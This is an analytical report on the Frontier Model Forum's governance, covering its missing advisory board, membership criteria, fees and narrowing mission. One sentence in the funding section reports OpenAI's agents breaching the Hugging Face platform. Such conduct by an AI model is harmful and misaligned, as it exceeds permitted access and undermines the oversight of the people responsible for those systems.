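When the founders appointed Meserole in October 2023, they repeated their July promise to set up an advisory board "over the coming months". Reuters included the plan in its headline, *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023).

Meserole made the promise more definite at the end of that year in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), which listed the advisory board among four initiatives for 2024. It said that the Forum would announce the board's members, "leaders with diverse expertise" who would help shape the Forum's work and research. The other three initiatives were a call for research proposals from the AI Safety Fund, a series of papers and the admission of new members, and the Forum carried out all three in 2024. The Fund opened its first round of grants in April, Amazon and Meta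 joined in May, and a brief on basic security practices followed in July. General inactivity therefore does not explain why the advisory board failed to appear.

The Frontier Model Forum's website still had the original wording about the advisory board ten months after the launch. A copy of *Our purpose* from 20 May 2024, the day Amazon and Meta joined, says the board will be set up in "the coming months".

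The December 2025 annual report names the operating board and thanks experts from industry, academia, civil society and the public sector for their time, but does not mention an advisory board. The website's governance text of 9 September 2026 does not mention one either, and describes only the executive director and the operating board.

Searches in several wordings found no appointment, list of advisers or record of a meeting. The board may still have existed, since the Forum could have consulted advisers in private. But a private board would not have met the 2023 promise, because Meserole had said that the Forum would announce the board's members.

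The Forum does not appear to have explained the change, so any explanation is a guess. It may have decided outside experts were more useful in working groups on particular subjects, where they could comment on a biosafety draft, for example, without also advising on strategy. Six competing companies may also have found it hard to agree on whom to invite.

The AI Safety Fund had an advisory committee, which was separate from the Forum's missing advisory board. According to the October 2023 announcement, it would include independent experts, company experts and people with experience of making grants. Its job was to support the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first ran the Fund. It could advise on research grants but had no role in the Forum's strategy. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the Fund's management. The annual report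 does not say whether the committee continued.

### What outside advisers could have changed

An advisory board would have had no formal power under the structure described in the tax return. Only voting members could appoint directors, and no decision needed the approval of anyone outside the board. Advisers would also have had no control over funding, since it came from members' fees.

Suppose the advisers had asked the Forum to publish a yearly table showing which members followed each of its recommendations. They could have explained why the public needed it and drafted the criteria. The directors would then have made the decision, and each of them worked for a company that the table would assess. If they had refused, the advisers could have accepted this or resigned. A public resignation might have embarrassed the companies, but it would also have ended the adviser's access.

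Advisers could still have influenced matters on which the companies had no strong or shared view. They might have suggested research topics, pointed out risks that a draft had missed or warned that people outside the industry would not understand a definition. For example, the founders' first definition of a frontier model, by its own wording, excluded every model already on the market. An outside reader could have caught this mistake, and the companies would have lost nothing by correcting it.

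Advisers might also have made the member firms' private exchanges of information easier to trust. An adviser who had seen a sample under a confidentiality agreement could have confirmed that the Forum's public description was fair. That would have served Meserole's aim of credible channels, since the public has more reason to believe an account that someone outside the companies has checked.

The advisory board's influence would have depended on rules that the founders never published. Advisers with fixed terms, a budget and the right to publish their recommendations could have made the directors publicly defend rejecting them. If the directors chose the advisers, set the agenda and kept the advice confidential, the board would have had little influence, but the Forum could still have used the advisers' names to appear more open than it was. Critics of the Forum therefore have reason to prefer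 no advisory board to a weak one.

Giving outsiders seats on the operating board would have changed more. An outside director could vote, see the same papers as the companies' representatives and insist that the minutes record an objection. But one or two outsiders could have decided a vote only when the six companies were divided.

### The case for a members-only board

Confidentiality is the best argument for keeping outsiders off the board. The six firms compete, and their information-sharing agreement covers ways around safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. A leak could help attackers or expose a company's plans to its rivals. Companies might share less if they did not know everyone who would see the information, and the Forum would be of little use if its members withheld their most serious findings.

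This argument applies more strongly to the exchanges than to the board. Meserole described the arrangement to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement" among the members, so it is separate from the Forum's governance. An outside director could vote on the budget and the research programme without receiving details of a particular vulnerability. The Forum has also accepted that some outsiders can handle sensitive material. Its March 2025 brief on reporting biological safety test results proposes three levels of disclosure, and the middle one lets companies share results within trusted networks of experts.

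A small board of company representatives can also make decisions quickly. Six people can meet at short notice, and each can find out what their employer will accept before the others spend time on a proposal. Outsiders would need time to learn the subject, and some might oppose a practice that all six companies were ready to adopt.

The Forum's record gives this argument only limited support. In October 2023 the Forum was already developing a process for developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but its members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025. Outside directors cannot have caused this 17-month delay, because there were none. Outsiders might have made it longer, but the companies' lawyers had to deal with antitrust and export control rules whoever was on the board, and a purely advisory panel could not have delayed a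 vote.

Supporters of the present structure can also argue that developers know how they train and test their most advanced models, and that much of this knowledge is unpublished. The Forum says on its website that it draws on the "technical and operational expertise of its member firms". People who have never worked on such a model may give advice that is impossible to follow or that addresses a problem developers have already solved.

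But researchers and security engineers hold most of that knowledge, and the companies have mostly sent policy staff to the board. Expertise is a good reason to fill the working groups with company specialists, but a weaker reason to exclude, for example, a biosecurity researcher from a board whose members are not biologists.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Forum member Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body that would test advanced models before their release. He wanted industry to pay for it, government to oversee it, and "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" to staff it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. This body would be much more independent than the Forum, but it would also have more need to be, because it would judge the companies' products, whereas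 the Forum mainly helps them exchange information and agree on good practice. Still, Hassabis evidently thought that people outside the companies could understand frontier models well enough to test them, which is harder than advising a trade association on its priorities.

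## The written entry rules and the entry of Amazon and Meta, 2024

By 2024 the Forum had written a fuller version of the founders' three membership conditions. A copy of its membership page from 8 September 2024 lists them as frontier AI capability, a track record of safety, and clear intentions to contribute. Amazon and Meta had joined almost four months earlier, so the Forum may not have judged them by this exact wording. The announcement of their entry describes a similar but looser test.

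### What an applicant has to show

Under the capability criterion, a company must provide evidence that it has "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". A leading model already on sale would be the clearest evidence. But the wording refers to ability, so an applicant might also cite its computing clusters, research staff or test results from an unreleased model. The page labels this requirement "Proven ability", which suggests a stricter reading, since a company usually proves an ability by using it.

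The first of the safety criterion's three parts is documentation. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and it must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A safety framework with thresholds would clearly satisfy this, though the word "guidelines" also allows something much less exact. Outsiders can check this part because it is the only one that requires a company to publish anything.

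A company must also have processes that assess its frontier models throughout their lifecycle and "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A written launch procedure that names the people who can stop a release would probably be enough. A launch the company had actually postponed would be better evidence, but because the rule says "may", a company that has never delayed a model can still qualify. The requirement also suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because a developer such as Meta can delay the release of an open-weight model but cannot suspend its deployment afterwards.

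Finally, the company must support AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. Contracts with outside testers, research grants or free access for academics could all count. "Support" is broad enough that a company could pay for university research on how to test models without ever letting an outsider test its own next one. An obvious way to show support is to donate to the AI Safety Fund, but the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 annual report lists only the four founders and several philanthropic donors as the Fund's supporters. Amazon and Meta must therefore have met this requirement in some other way, if the Forum asked them to.

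The third criterion is a commitment to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to support its safety work financially for at least three years. The page does not give the amount. This criterion is the simplest to satisfy, because a company could do so by signing a membership agreement. If the rule applied to Amazon and Meta from the day they joined, their minimum term runs to May 2027.

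The written rules also don't specify who decides on applications, how many votes an admission needs, how strong the evidence must be or whether a rejected company can appeal. They include an email address for enquiries. Amazon and Meta were most likely admitted by the board, which at the time consisted of the four founders' representatives and probably Meserole.

Companies were therefore judging their competitors. They had reason to be generous, because a new member pays a fee and can share warnings about attacks, but also to be strict, because it gets a say in recommendations that affect everyone's products. The Forum has not explained in detail why it admitted Amazon or Meta, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever turned a company down.

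### How the rules changed

*Frontier Model Forum*, Google's copy of the launch announcement, opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. The 2024 criterion changed this to "develop or deploy at scale". A cloud company that runs other developers' models for many customers can therefore qualify even if it has never trained a leading model. This matters for Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, and for Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's. The new wording can also admit a developer that trains a frontier model but keeps it for internal use, which the 2023 condition excluded.

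The page is inconsistent about this, however. Its introduction says the Forum seeks members with "a clear ability to develop and deploy frontier AI systems at scale", which a company that only hosts models would not meet. The criterion probably takes precedence, because it is more specific and sets out what firms "must" provide, but a board that wanted to refuse a cloud host could cite the introduction.

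The safety condition became easier to check. In 2023 an applicant had to show a "strong commitment", but by 2024 it needed published guidelines, a review process and evidence of support for outside research. The third condition also became more specific, changing from a general willingness to support the Forum to a minimum term for payments.

The rules show little sign of change after that. The December 2025 annual report gives the same three criteria in a sentence each and keeps the phrase "develop or deploy at scale". It omits the power to delay a model, the acknowledgement of risks and the three-year minimum. A one-page summary would naturally drop such details, so their omission is weak evidence that the Forum relaxed them. The definition of a frontier model on the Forum's website in September 2026 is identical to the one from September 2024.

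### The 12-month definition

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

Under the definition, a model counts as a frontier model on a given day if it beats every other model that was already in wide use 12 months earlier. It does not have to beat models that came into wide use later.

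This solves the main problem with the 2023 definition, under which a model lost its status on release. If a company releases the world's best model in January 2024 and a rival releases a better one that June, the first model remains a frontier model until June 2025, when the rival's has been in wide use for a year. Several companies can also qualify at once, since each needs to beat only models that have been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more organisations able to contribute to its work.

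The rule covers a wider range of ability when progress is faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. A company 12 months behind the leader therefore trailed by nearly twice as many points in the later period.

The Forum does not explain "widely deployed". A developer may first offer a model to a few testers, then to paying customers and only months later to everyone, and any of these dates could count as the start of wide deployment. The definition also names no benchmarks or assessments, and it does not say whether a model must outperform other models on every benchmark in the "range", on most of them or on average. Because the definition has "or" before high-risk assessments, a model with middling general scores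 might still qualify by leading on, for example, tests of help with cyber attacks.

### The definition applied to 20 May 2024

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index is one way to see how the rule would have applied to Amazon and Meta. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, so that models from different years can be compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI created the index after the Forum had admitted the two companies, so the Forum cannot have used it, and other measures could give different results.

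On 20 May 2024, the threshold was the best model in wide use by 20 May 2023. On this index, that was the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The table gives scores from Epoch AI's data, with uncertainty ranges, for GPT-4 and for models from the Forum's current members.

| Model | Company | Release date | Score | Range | Above GPT-4's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 | Sets the bar |
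| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 | Yes |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | 18 April 2024 | 122.5 | 120.4–126.5 | No |
| Phi-3-small | Microsoft | 23 April 2024 | 121.4 | 117.9–124.2 | No |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 125.9–132.7 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | Google | 14 May 2024 | 127.1 | 124.3–131.7 | Yes |
| *After Amazon and Meta joined:* | | | | | |
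| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 126.6–132.9 | Yes |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 3 December 2024 | 123.7 | 112.5–127.7 | No |

Llama 3-70B fell short of the bar by a little over three points, or about five months of progress at the pace before April 2024. The ranges overlap, so the index does not establish that Llama 3 was weaker. Epoch AI's separate analysis of the pace of progress fits the index to a longer run of data. It puts Llama 3 lower, at 119.1, but with a range from 94 to 125.

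The choice of GPT-4 version also matters. The June 2023 version scores only 121.7, slightly below Llama 3, but it was still a few weeks short of a year old on 20 May 2024. If the Forum considered that GPT-4 came into wide use only later in 2023, Llama 3 would have been compared with a weaker model from before GPT-4 and might have passed.

The evidence for Amazon is less direct. Its own models in May 2024 were the Titan family, and Epoch AI's analysis of the pace of progress, which covers 149 models, includes none from Amazon. According to a comment in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch prioritises evaluations of frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Amazon's Nova Pro came out more than six months after Amazon joined and still scored two points below the first GPT-4. The range around that score is wide and extends above the bar, but if this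 later model fell short, the Titan models very probably did too.

The bar was also unusually hard to pass in May 2024. GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, so a bar based on year-old models was close to the current frontier. The bar was only three points below GPT-4o, the strongest model in the table at that date. Two years later, the gap under the same rule was about 14 points, between OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026.

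By this index, Meta had not released a model of its own that met the definition when it joined, and Amazon almost certainly had not either. The Forum either used a more favourable measure or did not require applicants to have developed a qualifying model themselves.

The second explanation fits the Forum's own account better. According to its announcement, Amazon and Meta had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models". Meta could qualify by building one. It released Llama 3.1-405B nine weeks after joining, and the model scored about three points above GPT-4, so it must already have been far along in May. Amazon could qualify by deploying Anthropic's Claude models, to which it sold access, since Claude 3 Opus counted as a frontier model.

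Microsoft's place among the founders makes sense on the same basis. Its Phi-3-small model, with 7.4 billion parameters, was not comparable to GPT-4, but Microsoft offered GPT-4 to its customers. A strict rule that every member must have built a frontier model would have put Microsoft's membership in doubt, along with Amazon's and Meta's.

However, "building toward" is a much weaker test than the definition. Any well-funded developer can say it is building toward a frontier model, and the Forum has not said how close it must be. The existing members' judgement about Meta proved right within weeks, but a company reading only the 12-month definition could not have predicted it.

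A good argument for this flexibility is that frontier developers need to agree on tests and share warnings before a dangerous model is on the market, so admitting them only after release would be too late. The drawback is that two applicants with similar models could get different decisions depending on what the board believed about their plans.

### What the companies said

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in the announcement that Meta was committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem" and would use the Forum to identify and share best practices. He hoped the work would help AI meet needs "from healthcare to climate change". David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and senior vice president for global public policy, said Amazon would work with the others on "the science, standards, and best practices" of AI safety and security. He mentioned consumer safeguards and Amazon's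 efforts to build responsible AI tools into its products.

Neither man named a model, a dangerous capability or a point at which his company would hold back a release. Clegg's reference to openness came closest to the dispute over open weights, and the Forum did not address it in its own part of the text. In both statements a company describes itself on a day of good publicity, so they are poor evidence of a safety record. They also do not by themselves satisfy the requirement to acknowledge risks to public safety, because keeping products safe for consumers is a different and narrower subject.

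The Forum vouched for its new members in one sentence, crediting them with a "demonstrated track record of building safety mitigations into their development process". It did not describe the mitigations or link to a document. The sentence also omits public guidelines, outside evaluations and the power to delay a model, which all appear in the September text. The Forum may have shortened its criteria for the announcement, or may have written the fuller version afterwards.

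### Whether Amazon and Meta met the documentation rule

By May 2024, both companies had made some public statements about the risks. They had signed the White House commitments of July 2023. In October 2023, before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, they published accounts of their safety practices at the UK government's request. Together these probably satisfy the first half of the documentation rule, the acknowledgement that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society.

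It is more doubtful that Amazon and Meta met the second half of the requirement, which was to have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Neither company had a frontier safety framework when it joined, and both published one only in early 2025, more than eight months later. The idea was already familiar to the Forum's members, since Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before they joined.

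Amazon and Meta made a further commitment, announced the day after they joined. Besley (2024) listed both companies among the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit, in *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*, a report for the Independent on 21 May. They must have been preparing to sign while the Forum was considering their applications, and the board may have counted this in their favour. Still, they were promising future conduct, and under the September rule a company must already have disclosed its guidelines.

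Whether Amazon and Meta met the rule at entry depends on what counts as "guidelines". If a general public account of how a company tests its models and limits harm is enough, both companies could have met the rule with what they had published by the end of 2023. If the rule requires a full safety framework, neither company met it at entry. The first reading is closer to the rule's wording, which does not mention frameworks or thresholds. The Forum could remove the doubt by naming the documents it accepted from each company.

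## Fees, income and spending

Amazon and Meta also began sharing the Forum's costs when they joined. The Forum's only stated source of funding is fees from member firms. These brought in $2 million in its first accounting year, and its reported income rose to $3 million in the next. The Forum does not publish what each company pays, but both totals are consistent with each member paying about $500,000 a year.

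### The first year's accounts

The Forum's first Form 990, which Siviq republishes, covers 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. Siviq files it under 2024, but the Forum calls this period "FY 2023" in its answers. The Forum reported income of $2,001,096, including $2,000,000 in membership dues and no gifts or grants. It spent $1,026,420, about half of its income, and ended the year with net assets of $974,676.

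The Forum had not yet received much of that surplus in cash. It uses accrual accounting, which counts income when an organisation becomes entitled to it rather than when the money arrives. On 30 June 2024 it was still owed $500,000. It held $403,356 in cash and savings, enough for less than five months at the year's average rate of spending.

| Spending, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
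| Executive director's pay | $288,172 | 28.1% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 19.7% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16.1% |
| Other staff pay | $80,833 | 7.9% |
| Other outside services | $77,864 | 7.6% |
| Travel | $73,882 | 7.2% |
| Premises | $35,109 | 3.4% |
| Payroll taxes and staff benefits | $32,883 | 3.2% |
| Information technology | $24,634 | 2.4% |
| Accounting | $16,660 | 1.6% |
| Conferences and meetings | $3,953 | 0.4% |
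| Office costs, depreciation and subscriptions | $25,047 | 2.4% |
| **Total** | **$1,026,420** | **100%** |

The return gives two figures for Chris Meserole's pay, $288,172 in the list of expenses and $88,172 next to his name. They probably cover different periods. The IRS asks for the pay of named individuals by calendar year, in this case 2023, but for expenses by accounting year. Meserole started in October 2023, so the smaller figure would cover his first few months and the difference, exactly $200,000, would cover January to June 2024. That suggests a salary of about $400,000 a year. But the two figures differ by only one digit, so a typing error is also possible.

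The return lists one employee, but the IRS also requires this count for the calendar year. The Forum hired its second employee in March 2024, so it had at least two by June. The $80,833 for other staff covers at most four months, which would be high pay for one person but more ordinary for two.

Outside lawyers, accountants and other contractors cost $296,802, or 29 per cent of spending. The legal bill is not surprising, since a new organisation with four competing companies as members needs a lot of legal work. The advertising bill is harder to understand, because it was twice what the Forum paid all its staff other than Meserole, and the Forum did not explain what it was promoting. The Forum hosted working groups during the year but spent very little on meetings, perhaps because members lent their offices.

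The accounts leave out much of what the companies contributed. The Forum paid none of the companies' directors, and its expenses exclude the salaries of member employees who joined its working groups. The Forum would need a larger budget to do the same work with its own staff.

The return also gives some support to the Forum's statement that it does not lobby. The Forum ticked the box for organisations whose only lobbying was in-house and cost no more than $2,000. An outside accounting firm prepared the return, but this is the Forum's own declaration, and nobody audited its accounts that year.

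### Income and spending in the second year

In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum gives operating revenue of $2,000,000 for fiscal 2024 and $3,000,000 for fiscal 2025, but does not define these years. Fiscal 2024 is most likely the year covered by the tax return, because the revenue exactly matches the dues in the return. Fiscal 2025 would then run from July 2024 to June 2025. If the annual report instead used the return's naming, fiscal 2025 would have been only half over when the Forum published its results.

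The annual report divides spending into programmes, administration and development, and the tax return describes similar categories. Programmes are the Forum's publications and working groups, while development covers membership fees and the admission of new members. Programmes appear to have made up 55 per cent of spending in fiscal 2024 and 61 per cent in fiscal 2025, while administration fell from 42 to 35 per cent. Applied to the first year's accounts, the 2024 shares come to about $565,000 for programmes and $431,000 for administration. Administration's share normally falls once an organisation has paid its start-up costs.

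The Forum gives no dollar total for its spending in fiscal 2025 and no number of staff, so it is unclear whether the extra million dollars paid for more work or went into savings. The tax return for that year should show which. It was due by mid-May 2026 even with the usual extension, but in June Siviq still listed only the Forum's first return.

The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. Its money is separate from the Forum's yearly budget and several times larger. The Fund had more than $10 million at its launch in October 2023, and the annual report lists it at $12 million. The money came from the four founding companies, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a private donor. The Meridian Institute ran the Fund until 2025, when the Forum took over. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave more than $5.2 million to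 11 recipients, announced on 11 December 2025, according to the Forum's *Updates*. The Forum's tax returns from July 2025 onwards may include some of this money, so a jump in income would not necessarily mean higher membership fees.

### What each member probably pays

The first year's dues average $500,000 if divided among the four founders, or $333,333 if divided among all six current members. The second figure is a poor guide because Amazon and Meta belonged to the Forum for only the last six weeks of that year. In fiscal 2025, with six members for the whole year, the average was again $500,000.

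Individual members' fees may have differed widely from the average. For example, Google and Microsoft could have paid $750,000 each in the first year and Anthropic and OpenAI $250,000 each, for the same total of $2 million. New members might also pay for only part of a year. If Amazon and Meta had owed fees from the day they joined, an equal yearly rate would have been about $473,000.

Still, a flat fee of $500,000 is the simplest explanation. Amazon and Meta increased the Forum's income by $1 million when they joined, or $500,000 each. The $500,000 still outstanding in June 2024 would also equal one company's fee. If the largest companies paid more, Amazon and Meta should have added more than the average. In the example above, they would have added $1.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million. But the Forum could have given them a discount or changed its rates, so the figures do not prove that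 everyone pays the same.

A flat fee would also suit the Forum's governance, because each voting member appoints one director. The AI Alliance, which runs another 501(c)(6) association for AI companies, links payment to influence more openly. Its published yearly dues are $1,250 for companies with fewer than 100 people, $15,000 for medium-sized ones and $50,000 for large ones. Invited "anchor" members pay $75,000 and get a seat on a steering committee. The Forum's probable fee is nearly seven times the anchor rate.

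A developer that trains frontier models can afford $500,000 a year, since one training programme costs hundreds of millions. That sum is harder to afford for a company that qualifies by running other developers' models, or for a small laboratory that would also have to release staff for working groups. Organisations can join the AI Alliance's charity without paying if they contribute time or other resources. The Forum's published criteria include no such alternative.

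### The three-year minimum

The Frontier Model Forum's September 2024 membership criteria do not specify when the three-year minimum for financial support starts or what happens when it ends. The dates that follow are therefore calculated rather than taken from published terms.

The founders' three-year minimum commitment would end in late 2026 if it began in late 2023, but it ended on 30 June 2026 if they agreed to pay for three accounting years from July 2023. Amazon and Meta's minimum commitment would last until May 2027, or until the end of June 2027 if their fees began with the next accounting year.

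The founders may never have had such a minimum. The Forum reported in its tax return that it established membership criteria and an application process during its first accounting year. The founders were already members, so they did not need to apply. They could have accepted the same terms in their own agreement, but the Forum has not published one.

A three-year commitment would let a small organisation like the Forum hire staff and start projects that take more than a year. At $500,000 a year, each company would owe at least $1.5 million in total. The commitment also gives the Forum some protection when it publishes something a member dislikes, because that company would still owe its fee for the rest of the term. How much protection it gives depends on whether the Forum could enforce payment.

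The protection is weakest near the end of a term. The four founders joined at the same time, so their commitments would also end at the same time. If all members pay equal fees, the founders provide two-thirds of the Forum's income. All four were still members in October 2026, but they may not have committed to another three years.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the Forum's founders, are planning a separate standards body. If all members pay equal fees, the Forum would lose $1.5 million a year if these three left, equal to half its fiscal 2025 income. Its June 2024 net assets would have covered that loss for about eight months, once it had collected the unpaid $500,000. The companies could belong to both organisations, so these figures show how much the Forum depends on them, not whether they will leave.

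### Whether the Forum can criticise the companies that pay for it

The Forum depends on fees from six companies, which gives it a strong reason not to criticise them. If all six pay the same fee, each provides a sixth of the Forum's income, and losing one could mean cutting staff. The fee is trivial to Google or Microsoft. A member that objected to a draft could threaten to leave. Leaving would lose it little money, but it would also lose access to the other firms' warnings about attacks.

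The argument for member fees is that every source of money has drawbacks. A government that paid for the Forum could change its priorities after an election, and companies might be less willing to share their weaknesses with a body that depended on a regulator. A philanthropic donor might favour research on the risks it considers most important. Splitting the fees equally among six companies also limits each company's influence, because no single firm pays for most of the work.

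This argument is strongest when members disagree. If five companies support a recommendation and one opposes it, the Forum can afford to go ahead. The argument is much weaker when all six share an interest, such as avoiding an expensive outside test, because the Forum has no other source of money to fall back on. The Forum also doesn't avoid donors entirely, since philanthropists helped pay for the research fund it now manages.

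Donor-funded groups can investigate a developer without asking it for money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's next wave of funding depends on two AI stock market listings, so donor funding is also tied to the industry's success. That tie is looser than a membership fee, because OpenAI cannot end Redwood's grant by leaving an association.

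Replacing the fees with donations would not by itself lead the Forum to criticize its members, because representatives of the six companies would still sit on its board and decide what it does. Fees are a reasonable way to fund shared research and private warnings, which mainly require the companies to trust one another, but a poor way to fund judgments about whether a member has behaved safely. The Forum could slightly reduce doubts about its independence by publishing its fees and renewal dates, which would show whether any company pays more than the others and when each is free to leave.

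## How the stated mission narrowed, 2023 to 2026

The member firms now fund a narrower programme than the founders announced. In July 2023 the Forum had four objectives, including support for uses of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. By December 2025 it had three, all concerning the safety and security of frontier models, and it was concentrating on weapons and cyber attacks. The Forum had turned to these threats in its practical work by August 2024, several months before it made them central to its stated mission.

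### The mission texts compared

The table below compares five versions of the Frontier Model Forum's mission. The earliest is from the launch announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. The next two are from the Forum's August 2024 progress update and *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), which it sent to the US standards agency that September. The fourth is from *FMF Response* (2025), which answered a White House request for views on the AI Action Plan. The last is from the Forum's December 2025 annual report, and its website still had the same wording on 9 September 2026.

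| Date | Stated purpose | Aims | Risks mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | "Safe and responsible development" of frontier models | Safety research; best practices and public understanding; shared knowledge; applications for society's problems | "Trust and safety risks" and "a wide range of potential risks" |
| 29 August 2024 | "To advance frontier AI safety" | Best practices; scientific research; information-sharing | Biological and cyber threats to public safety |
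| 9 September 2024 | "Safe development and deployment" | Best practices; independent research; information-sharing | Major risks to public safety and critical infrastructure, such as CBRN threats; bias, in a footnote |
| 14 March 2025 | "Secure development and deployment" | Industry best practices | Risks to national security and public safety, primarily CBRN and advanced cyber threats |
| December 2025 and September 2026 | "Frontier AI safety and security" | Best practices and standards; the science; information-sharing | "Significant risks to public safety and security", including CBRN and advanced cyber threats |

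The Forum's description of its mission changed in stages. *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), dated 3 December, still described the Forum's purpose as "safe" development, but already mentioned risks to "public safety and security". The March 2025 response is the first of these documents in which the Forum says its efforts focus primarily on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The Forum was writing to the White House, so it may have chosen "secure" partly to suit that audience. Two weeks later, Meserole used "safety and security" in a public announcement.

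### What the Forum dropped and what it added

The objective on applications disappeared first. The founders repeated it in October 2023, but in December the Frontier Model Forum summed up its mission as the safe development and deployment of frontier AI, without mentioning applications. The current text still gives social benefit as a reason for the safety work, saying the Forum wants advanced AI to be safe and secure so that it can "meet society's most pressing needs". The Forum no longer promises to support that benefit directly.

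Dropping the objective ended little actual work, because the founders had never attached a project to it. The closest thing to one was a brief for cybersecurity professionals on using frontier AI for defence, which the Forum published in November 2024, after it had dropped the objective. The founders had given cyber threats, climate change and cancer as examples, and the Forum's list of publications contains nothing comparable on the last two.

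The founders had also wanted to help the public understand what frontier models can do and how they affect people. In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum was still "especially committed" to sharing what it learned with the general public. Its current third mandate, on information-sharing, lists government, academia, civil society and industry, but not the public. The change is mostly in the stated commitment, since the Forum still publishes its briefs for anyone to read.

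The change in the research aim could matter more. In September 2024 the Forum supported "independent research", while its current mandate is to advance "the science" of frontier AI safety and security. Member companies could do that entirely with their own staff, whereas independent research requires someone outside them. The Forum's home page still had the older aim, "Advance science and independent research", on 22 November 2026. The page also featured a report from April 2025, so the Forum may not have updated it.

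Outside researchers have continued to receive money. SecureBio used a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, on solving practical problems in virus research. The test is meant to show whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum reported in December 2025 that these prompts would be published only after a review of whether releasing them was dangerous. It also said it would spend the rest of the Fund on "narrowly-scoped" projects.

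"Security" is the main addition to the mission. The Forum uses the word for protecting models from thieves and saboteurs, and also for protecting the public from attacks that use models. It was already doing both kinds of work before it added the word to its mission. It published a brief on basic security practices in July 2024 and told the US standards agency that September that security was "inextricably linked with safety".

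The Forum also replaced the "wide range of potential risks" of 2023 with a focus on severe misuse. The current text does not rule out other subjects, since the Forum says it focuses "primarily" on significant risks to public safety and security, "including" CBRN and cyber threats. But work on biased hiring software, for example, would be much harder to justify under the current mission than under the founders' announcement.

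### Societal risks in the membership rules

The Forum asks applicants to address a broader range of risks than it describes as its own focus. On 15 June 2025, its membership page still required companies to acknowledge "both public safety and societal risks" and to publish guidelines on "those risks". A copy of the page from 20 March 2026, held by the third-party site Longterm Wiki, has the same wording on societal risks. By then, the Forum had been describing its own focus as CBRN and cyber threats for a year.

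Read strictly, the rule requires an applicant to have guidelines on societal harms. The applicant would get little help from the Forum in writing them, because none of the issue briefs or technical reports on the Forum's list has a title about bias, employment, privacy or disinformation. The July 2026 brief on testing models in several languages could easily have covered unequal treatment of different groups, but it is about CBRN and cyber risks.

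The Forum may have overlooked the difference. The June 2025 membership page also kept the older phrase "safe development and deployment", which suggests that nobody had revised the page. Alternatively, the Forum may expect each company to handle societal risks by itself while the six work together on weapons and cyber attacks. That would be reasonable, but neither page describes such a division of labour.

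### The workstreams by date

The Forum organises its technical work into workstreams, each bringing together specialists on one subject. The table's first and third rows come from the August 2024 update and the annual report. The other two come from the menu of the Forum's website as it appeared on 1 June 2025 and 14 March 2026.

| Date | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Biology, cyber, AI security, safety evaluations, safety frameworks |
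| June 2025 | AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security, Safety Frameworks |
| December 2025 | AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security, Frontier AI Frameworks |
| March 2026 | AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security, Frontier Frameworks |

In August 2024, three of the Forum's five workstreams already dealt with biology, cyber threats or model security. The other two covered general questions, such as how much testing is enough and what a safety framework should contain. The Forum later stopped listing evaluations as a separate workstream, but its annual report lists the evaluations briefs under frameworks, so it seems to have merged the two.

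In March 2025 the Forum told the White House that it focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, but it listed workstreams only for model security, cyber capabilities and biology. It held virtual consultations on nuclear security that July and October, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which ran them with the Forum. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page gives attacks on sites that process radioactive material as an example of misuse. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which the Forum published in January 2026, also covers models that help someone acquire nuclear material.

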